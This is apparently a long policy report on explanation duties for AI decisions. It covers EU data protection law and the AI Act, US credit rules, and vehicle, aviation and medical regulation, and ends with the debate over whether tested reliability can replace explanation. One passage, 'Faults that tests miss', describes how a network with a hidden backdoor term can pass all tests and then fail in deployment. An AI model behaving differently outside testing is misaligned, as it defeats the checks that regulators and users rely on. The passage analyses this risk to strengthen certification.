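The published rule is accurate, and she can check it and use it to get a smaller loan, with repayments of up to €750. But the same rule also sent the network the applicants it went on to approve, so the rule can't explain why the network refused her. It also gives her no reason to look for the mistake in her file.

### What the GDPR gives her

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

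There are three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her ask for a person to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require lenders to provide the same information even if she doesn't ask. Two court cases have clarified who must provide this information and what it must contain.

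### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

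The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if it "plays a determining role in the granting of credit". The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. The same gap could arise if the invented lender bought its network from another company. The lender would know what triggers the network, because it wrote that rule, but perhaps only the supplier could find out why the network refused somebody.

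The ruling also makes it hard for the lender to present the published rule as the real decision and the network's output as a technical step, because the output determines whether the applicant gets the loan. The same would probably hold if an employee approved every refusal without looking at it, but the CJEU did not rule on that situation. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another.

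### The procedure "actually applied"

In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

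A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she needed to know. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

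In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The credit agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in a way that was easy to understand, and the person affected had to be able to tell which of her personal data it had used. The court held that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

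The GDPR therefore requires the lender to give the reasons for the outcome and an outline of the procedure, but not the full computation. The trigger belongs in that outline because it is part of the procedure. Explaining only the trigger is not enough, because that leaves out the data the network used to refuse the loan.

The lender's best counter-argument comes from the same judgment, in which the CJEU suggested that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. The lender could reply that it had already published such an explanation, since repayments of €750 would have led to an approval. That is true only because the smaller application would never have reached the network. The judges said the main purpose of the right to an explanation was to let people contest decisions effectively, and the applicant could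 not do that because she would still not know which of her data the network had used.

She could also ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 and look for mistakes herself. She would learn from the reasons for the decision which entry mattered.

The lender might refuse to say more because its model is a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company claiming this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court found that EU law did not allow this. A lender can therefore ask to keep some details confidential, but it can't decide by itself to explain only when the AI intervenes.

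### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, contains a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask for one if an organisation made a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

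According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the main exclusion from Article 86 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A household that lost power because of a neural grid controller could not use the article to find out why.

Under Article 86, the organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The lender's published rule covers much of the first requirement because it shows when the network takes over, but the lender would also need to say that the network's refusal is final. The rule doesn't cover the second requirement. Of the laws considered here, Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of when the AI intervenes, but it also requires the reasons for the decision.

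Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. No person took part in refusing the applicant in the example, so the applicant would normally rely on the GDPR. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the Act was adopted concluded that the new right could still be useful even if one accepts that the GDPR already contains one. It is clearly useful when an employee seriously considers the network's output and then makes up their own mind, because Article 86, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

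How much detail the "main elements" must include is open to argument. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in the Austrian case also applies to the AI Act. It wants companies to disclose the specific data they used and how those data led to the outcome, in enough detail for people to recognise a breach of the law, such as missing human oversight. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. These are proposals from a campaigning organisation, and the wording of Article 86 seems to require less.

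BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's principle that the content of an explanation often depends on the right it supports. People with a right to correct errors need to see the errors, and those with a right against discrimination need to see which factors counted. By this principle, explaining the trigger would be enough for someone who only wanted to dispute being sent to the network, for example because the lender had recorded the wrong income.

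### Refusing credit in the United States

American law requires a shorter explanation but is more specific about what counts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Regulation B expressly states that it is insufficient to say that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. A letter that only described the 30 per cent rule and reported the network's refusal would come very close to giving both of these answers.

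The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may, for example, write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

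So the United States requires reasons for the outcome, but they only have to name the main factors, not explain the computation. Even so, the words "length of residence" would help the applicant more than the entire published rule, because somebody who has lived at the same address for six years would be surprised to see them and might check her file.

The interpretation also covers lenders that combine two methods, although it was written for a scoring system followed by a person's judgement:

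- If the applicant passes the first stage and fails the second, the reasons must come from the second.
- If the first stage neither approves nor refuses the application, and the lender refuses it after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages.
- If one factor leads to an automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that factor.

The invented lender is most like the second case, because its rule neither approves nor refuses large loans. The notice should therefore include the size of the repayments as well as the network's reasons. A trigger can be a sufficient reason, as in the third case. If the lender refused every loan above 30 per cent, the rule would be the whole explanation because there would be no network to explain.

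Lenders also can't avoid these duties by pointing to a credit agency's score. Another American law requires them to disclose the main factors that lowered a score they used, but the CFPB notes that they must still give the specific reasons for the refusal.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular, a policy statement for enforcement agencies, confirming that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they used complex algorithms. In September 2023, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* warned lenders not to choose the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if it was inaccurate. For example, if an algorithm refused somebody because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they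 shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other documents. The bureau argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the bureau was cutting back its enforcement. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

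*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a circular from May 2026 with much the same content as the one from 2022. This may be a mix-up, because the CFPB's own summary of its recent actions doesn't mention a new circular.

The law, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons, and circulars never created legal obligations. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the summary in the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* mentions no change to refusal notices. Applicants now have less clarity about how the rules apply to algorithms. Federal enforcement is also less likely, but state attorneys general can still enforce the law.

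### Five letters the lender could send

The three laws would treat the lender's possible answers differently. No court has ruled on letters exactly like these, so several entries are judgements about how the rules would probably apply.

| Answer to the applicant | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your repayments exceeded 30 per cent of your income, so our network decided." | Not enough | Covers the AI's role, but not the main elements of the decision | Not enough |
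| "Your score was too low." | Not enough | Probably not enough | Expressly insufficient |
| The network's complete code and internal values | Not enough | Probably not enough | Not enough without specific reasons |
| "Length of residence." | Probably too little | Unclear | Enough, if it was the only principal reason from the network and the lender adds the repayments |
| "With two years at your address, we would have approved the loan." | Possibly enough, with an outline of the procedure and the data used | Probably enough, with the AI's role | Enough on the same conditions as the previous answer |

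The third letter is a reminder that a lender could disclose everything about the computation and still not give the applicant a usable reason.

### Can a lender give reasons for an opaque model?

Regulators and courts have generally held companies responsible for explaining decisions made with complex models. The CJEU held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain. The CFPB took the same position in its circulars, including for "black-box" models that lenders might not understand well enough to meet their obligations. On this view, a lender that can't find out why its model rejects applicants should not use it for credit decisions.

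Credit union associations disagreed about how much this would affect lenders. In CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022), one association saw no new interpretation of the rules in the first circular and expected little effect. Another feared that the bureau's approach could discourage its members from testing new technology. Both could be right, because an old duty can still deter lenders from using new models if those models make it harder to meet. The law firm Covington went further in *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023), arguing that the second circular conflicted with existing law, created uncertainty and showed hostility to new technology, and that the bureau had written it without consulting the public.

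A lender can produce some accurate reasons without understanding its network, by running the application again with one entry changed. If the network rejects the application with six months at the address and approves it with two years, the fifth letter is true, however the network produced either result. The lender has to keep the exact version of the network that made the decision, since retraining could change the result.

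This is safer than taking the reasons from a simpler model that imitates the network. Rudin warns that such a model can rely on different factors than the network does. If it did, the refusal notice would break the rule that reasons must describe the factors actually considered.

But a true reason can still be a poor one to give. Suppose the network refuses people only if they have lived at their address for less than a year and have less than €2,000 in savings. The applicant has €1,500. Changing either entry would have led to an approval, so the lender could truthfully tell her that she needed another €500 in savings. She might spend months saving it and never discover the mistake about her address.

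The choice of reasons is partly a matter of convention even for a simple points system. The CFPB accepts at least two methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest gaps. With some invented figures, the two methods disagree about the main reason:

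| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Savings | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| Payment history | 40 | 42 | 45 |

The applicant's largest gap is 15 points, for length of residence, when compared with people who just passed, but 20 points, for savings, when compared with all applicants. The difference does little harm if the lender reports both factors, and the bureau's interpretation suggests that up to four reasons can be useful. A neural network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so the lender has to choose how to divide the result among the factors before making either comparison. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results, but without a points system there may be nothing to compare those results with.

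The applicant can't check any of this herself, because she can't run the network. The Austrian customer noticed a problem only because the agency's explanation suggested good credit and the phone company had still turned her down. A more plausible explanation could have been just as wrong without anyone noticing. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, so an authority could have the application rerun with the change named in the letter to see whether it reverses the refusal. It could also test changes that the lender chose not to mention.

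## What do safety regulators require to be explained or proved?

The loan applicant needs reasons to challenge a decision a company has already made about her. Safety regulators usually step in earlier, when they decide whether a product may go on sale or into service. They can ask its maker to explain when the AI intervenes, explain how it acts, record events or prove that the product performs well enough. For some aircraft software, it is roughly true that regulators will accept an opaque policy if the maker limits what it can do and proves that the limits hold. This describes European rules on human oversight and American rules on medical software less well.

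### What human overseers must understand

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 13 requires the company that makes such a system to tell the organisation that uses it about the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures.

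Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
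- interrupt it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state.

A power grid operator could know that an AI acts when a line reaches 90 per cent of its limit and still be unable to do most of this. The operator can't tell from that rule which grids the policy performs badly on, what a proposed change to a substation should achieve, or how to undo the change.

Article 14 doesn't require an interpretable policy, though. It refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", so a maker can apparently use an opaque network if operators can interpret its output correctly. Test results from several grids, a simulation of each proposed action and a way to reverse it would give operators much of what they need.

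Article 12 gives makers a lot of freedom over what to record, except in systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A log of each time the trigger fired would be easy to produce but probably not enough if the danger builds up during the response. On the 737 MAX, investigators also needed to know how far MCAS had moved the stabiliser each time and what the pilots did about it.

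The duty to keep people aware of over-reliance is unusual, because it brings a concept from psychology into law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say that responsibility for reducing this bias is divided unevenly between the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. Awareness may not be enough, since people who know they tend to trust a machine can still trust it too much.

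A stop button helps only if stopping is safe and somebody has time to press it. For fast systems, most of the protection has to come from limits engineers build in beforehand. Article 14 allows makers to build oversight measures into the system, but the abilities it lists are clearly those of people who have time to think.

### When the AI Act's requirements apply

None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

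Many older systems will be exempt from the requirements. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The July regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the definition still includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. A grid controller installed only to save money could therefore be a safety component if its failure might cause a dangerous blackout. A household that lost power would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, but the grid's operators would have to understand the controller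 well enough to oversee it.

Articles 12 to 14 don't apply directly to cars or aircraft. The EU regulates those mainly through their own safety laws, and only a few provisions of the AI Act cover them. The July regulation moved machinery, such as factory robots, into the same group. The requirements in Articles 12 to 14 can still affect these products indirectly. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components, and it must add matching ones to the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

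### Recording who was driving

The rules for cars come largely from the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over, and events such as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions.

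This is mostly a record of the gate. It shows investigators whether the person or the software had control at a given moment, which is very important for deciding who was responsible, but it doesn't show why the software took a particular action, such as steering left.

Such a record can leave out a lot. In the Cruise accident, the same kind of log would have shown the collision and the start of the pull-over, but not the software's mistake about what the car had hit.

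Regulation 157 doesn't rely on the recorder to make cars safe. It also sets requirements for the response. In the original version, which allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cut in front of it if the time to collision at that moment was greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. Some conditions on the other vehicle's movement also applied. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared just avoids a crash, and the second adds a short delay. If the difference in speed is 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car must avoid the collision whenever it has more than about 1.18 seconds.

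The formula in effect specifies a result and the conditions under which the car has to achieve it, so a manufacturer can meet the requirement with a neural network or with a page of readable rules. This is far more informative about safety than a trigger alone, but only for the situation it describes, and someone had to think of vehicles cutting in before they could write a test for it.

### A safety case for driverless cars

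Because regulators can't list every situation a driverless car will meet, the newer UN rules put less weight on fixed tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted them on 24 June 2026, and that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The rules come in two versions, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation for countries with a different approval system, such as the United States. UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force, so Regulation 185 should take effect in early 2027.

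The manufacturer's main document is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules don't set a single numerical safety threshold. The January 2026 draft required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

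According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a manufacturer to test its automated driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to show that the system can safely do everything that driving involves. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning an organised way to find and control risks across the company, and monitor the cars after selling them. UN News (2026) adds that the safety management systems must be audited.

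A manufacturer could build this argument from test results, response limits and accident data without showing how a network arrives at each command. This supports the guess that regulators will accept an opaque policy. However, the rules require something weaker than proof. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the working group explained during the drafting that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An authority has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and two authorities could reasonably disagree.

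This flexibility lets a safety case combine weaker kinds of evidence. That helps because, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows, no company could drive far enough before its first sale to prove by mileage alone that its cars match human drivers. A safety case's weakness is that the manufacturer writes it. Boeing failed to update an important safety assessment after it made MCAS more powerful, and a safety case could go out of date in the same way. Audits and monitoring on the road should make that less likely.

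In October 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed proposals for a second phase of the rules, including a plan for recovering when a whole fleet fails at once. The topics that still need work include how to test whether a safety case is suitable.

The invented car wouldn't fall under Regulation 185, because a person normally drives it and the network takes over only in emergencies. Its manufacturer could still learn from the regulation's approach. A safety case for the car would have to cover when the gate opens, what the network then does, and how it returns control to the driver.

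### Aircraft: proof around an unproven function

ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft systems, comes closest to allowing an opaque policy as long as its limits are proved. It describes how to use runtime assurance so that an aircraft can fly with a complex function that engineers can't prove is safe. As in the Simplex architecture, engineers have to prove the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function, but they don't have to explain the complex function.

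The standard is voluntary, so an aviation authority has to accept it before a manufacturer can use it to meet a legal requirement. It also does not support the invented car as it stands, because the car's neural network takes over when danger appears. That makes the network the recovery function, which is one of the parts engineers would have to prove.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects more explanation. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes the agency's aim of supporting systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". If the agency keeps to that aim, reliability alone won't be enough.

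EASA's earlier guidelines on machine learning also list "learning assurance" and "AI explainability" as separate topics. Learning assurance is evidence that engineers chose suitable data and trained and tested the network properly. Explainability means giving people understandable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. The guidelines distinguish the needs of engineers and investigators, who can study a system at length, from those of pilots and air traffic controllers, who have to use it as they work.

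EASA's position conflicts most clearly with the idea that proof can replace explanation, but the conflict is limited. In a paper for a 2026 meeting, EASA describes the necessary information as the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and says the level of explanation should suit the situation. A pilot might therefore need to know what an AI will do next and when to distrust it, but not the calculation behind each command.

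The same paper states that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training. EASA therefore looks at how a network was made as well as what it does. Neither an explanation of the trigger nor a run of successful tests would show how the network was made. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". People need training, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover.

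Under a proposal from EASA, how much evidence a manufacturer needs would depend partly on how much authority the AI has. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal classifies systems by their authority and also considers their effect on safety. A system that only suggests a route would face lighter demands than one that flies it. The proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect that framework to existing aviation rules.

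### Medicine: explain the advice or face a review

US law gives makers of software that advises doctors a reason to explain the software's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate such software as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that doctors or other health professionals can independently review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

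The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out what this involves. It isn't legally binding, and makers can use other methods that achieve the same result. The FDA recommends that they describe, in plain language:

- which medical information the software uses
- the general method, such as a statistical model or machine learning
- the data behind it, so that doctors can judge whether it represents their patients
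- the results of clinical studies that tested it
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data.

A summary of good performance isn't enough to meet the FDA's criterion. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance, but it fails because doctors can't see exactly which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors most influenced the advice. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, identifies the information it uses but fails because it doesn't provide the full studies it relies on or show which of them best match the patient.

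Software that fails the test is a device, and the FDA may require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it, but failing doesn't in itself bar hospitals from using it. A maker can therefore explain the advice and avoid the review, or keep the model opaque and submit to regulation. This supports the idea that regulators accept opaque systems, but it is also an unusual use of explanation, because the doctor's check replaces the regulator's.

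Explanation can keep only some software from being classed as a medical device. A program that analyses a medical image, or alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, is a device however well its maker explains it. A sepsis alarm that sounded whenever a patient's temperature was above 39°C and their heart rate above 120 would still be a device, even though any nurse could understand the trigger. The FDA reasons that people who have to act urgently can't consider other information properly and are more likely to follow the machine.

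*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA event in March 2026, adds that alerts and predictions about the next 24 hours aren't automatically disqualified. The test is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis for the advice. Software that uses a large language model can also qualify if it allows a real review.

The FDA has no specific recommendations for testing whether doctors can carry out such a review, although it may ask makers for evidence from tests with users. This seems like a serious gap, because a doctor who feels able to review a recommendation could be wrong, like many participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

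The criterion is also a problem for hybrids. A program might suggest allergy drugs using readable rules for 80 per cent of patients and an opaque network for the rest. Under the law, the doctor must not be meant to rely primarily on "any of such recommendations", so explaining the recommendations for the 80 per cent would probably not make up for not explaining those for the others. The maker could explain the network's advice too, or limit the program to patients covered by the rules.

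### What each set of rules requires

| Rules | About the trigger | About the response | Other evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | Part of understanding the system | People must be able to interpret, override and stop it | Automatic logs, information on accuracy | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 157 | A record of when control changes | Must achieve set results, such as avoiding some collisions | Tests | In force |
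| UN Regulation 185 | Part of the safety case | Must be free of unreasonable risk | Audits, tests, monitoring on the road | Adopted in June 2026 |
| EASA's AI framework | Part of explaining the system's function and limits | Explanation to suit the user and situation | Evidence about data and training | Proposed |
| ASTM F3269 | Engineers must prove the monitor and switch | Engineers must prove the recovery, but not the complex function | Acceptance by an aviation authority | Voluntary standard |
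| FDA guidance | Inputs and general method | Doctors must be able to review the basis for the advice | Clinical results, or regulation as a device | Final, not binding |

Regulators' requirements depend largely on whether a person has time to use an explanation. A doctor choosing an allergy drug can check the reasons and disagree, so the FDA will rely on that check. Nobody can review a steering command in the second before a crash, so the rules for cars focus on results. For the same reason, the FDA does not let makers of urgent medical alarms rely on explanations.

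This pattern has exceptions. However fast the system acted, accident investigators have time to use explanations that were useless to the driver. Pilots may need to understand in advance how a fast system behaves, even if they can't follow it while it is acting.

The pattern suggests that a regulator should ask mainly for limits on the invented car's network and evidence of its performance. The manufacturer would need the 1.5-second rule to define which situations to test, but could not offer it as its only evidence under any of the rules in the table.

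## Can evidence of reliability replace an explanation of how the AI acts?

The rules for cars let a manufacturer rely mainly on evidence of performance. Some philosophers defend that approach more generally, mostly in debates about medical AI. Applied to a system with a readable trigger, their argument would run like this:

1. People rightly rely on treatments and experts whose workings they can't follow.
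2. Tested performance is what justifies this reliance.
3. Engineers can test an opaque policy in the same way.
4. A readable trigger and good test results are therefore enough.

### Aspirin and algorithms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) write that doctors also use MRI scanners they can't fully explain and are still responsible for mistakes made with them. A plausible explanation can do harm. For a long time, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

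Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. People also decide how an algorithm works, which nobody did for aspirin.

People may not need an opaque model if a simple one predicts just as well. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person but predicts re-arrest no better than three short rules based on age and past crimes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a test on correctly completed forms would not reveal this problem. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin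 suspects many don't know they should.

This objection is weaker where the opaque system performs better, as the best network did on the large simulated power grid. Some authors call a preference for interpretable medical AI a possible "lethal prejudice", because less accurate systems miss more diseases. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that doctors may prefer interpretable systems, and a system helps only if doctors use it. Suppose that, among 100 cancer patients, doctors use an opaque system for 60 and it finds 95 per cent of their tumours, or use an interpretable system for 80 and it finds 90 per cent. The opaque system finds 57 tumours and the interpretable one 72. Whether doctors' use of the two systems would differ that much is an empirical question.

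### What counts as reliable?

Under Durán and Jongsma's theory of computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Doctors could therefore trust a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses without knowing how it does so. They would need evidence from checks against known answers and experiments, tests of whether results are quirks of the model, the system's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

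A high score alone would not satisfy this standard. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photos. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified 95 per cent of faces correctly, but the score is the chance that it ranks a random "criminal" above a random "non-criminal". Either way, Durán argues that facial features alone cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal. A manufacturer that published 3,000 harmless engagements but nothing about how it built and maintained its network would also fall short of Durán's standard.

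Véliz and colleagues find the role of transparency in computational reliabilism unclear. Durán and Jongsma say that the theory doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Their main objection to transparency is that software that explains a black box can itself be opaque, so it would need explaining too. Rudin avoids this problem by replacing the black box with a model that people can read directly.

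In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, almost fifty researchers also argue against explaining black boxes after the fact. They want experts to verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can be based on consistent performance without understanding the mechanism. They cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems, most of which gave shallow explanations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance, and that people may be unable to use even an accurate explanation. These are good reasons not to accept a poor explanation in place of tests, but they don't show that tests are enough.

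### Faults that tests miss

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can pass every test of their predictions equally well and still behave very differently later. Their proof uses an input, v, that is always 0 during testing. Suppose network A ignores v, while network B is identical except that it adds W × v to the score that determines whether the car brakes:

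score_B = score_A + W × v

As long as v is 0, both networks give the same output, however many trials testers run. A statistical test that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound networks would therefore reject B only 5 per cent of the time. But if v is 1 in a tenth of real engagements and W is large enough to prevent braking, B fails in all of those engagements.

Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that most networks contain such a fault. Realistic examples include a deliberately planted backdoor and a sensor that gives no signal in normal conditions. The proof also applies only to tests under the original conditions, so testers who set v to 1 would expose B at once. But they would have to think of trying that, whereas someone with access to the network's internals might find W without knowing what to look for.

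Even a network without hidden faults can become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly links a postcode near a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may then overestimate how serious cancers from that postcode are, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. Véliz and colleagues say only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment, so their remedy is a better test rather than an explanation. But a doctor who knew the algorithm used postcodes would have reason to question it as soon as the factory closed.

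Retraining can correct outdated assumptions, but it also changes the system that people tested. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that extra data can reduce accuracy, and that even reordering the same training data can produce a substantially different model. Two patients with identical symptoms might get different diagnoses if one is seen before an update and the other after. An update could similarly change how the invented car swerves without changing the published 1.5-second rule.

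Defenders of reliability can accept all this. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) treats a tool as reliable only under a specified range of conditions, and Durán and Jongsma note that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A manufacturer could state the conditions under which it tested the network, keep the network fixed between updates and retest it after each one.

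Showing that an AI is reliable in rare conditions takes a lot of data. If only 30 of 3,000 harmless engagements happened on ice, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10 per cent for the rate of harm on ice, at 95 per cent confidence. Track tests and simulations can fill some of the gaps if engineers know which conditions matter.

### Averages and individuals

A person with a complaint may belong to a group for which the AI's average reliability is misleading. Hatherley points out that an AI could be more reliable than doctors across a whole population but less reliable for one community or disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other.

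*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers the partial reply that reliability gives people "defeasible" reasons to accept a result, meaning reasons that other evidence can outweigh. The loan applicant's six years at the same address are such evidence, but she can't know that they matter unless the lender explains the network's result. Reliability may therefore justify the lender's general use of the network, but it doesn't give her what she needs to contest the refusal.

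Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction doesn't determine which doctor is right, so Durán and Jongsma want people to deliberate before acting on it.

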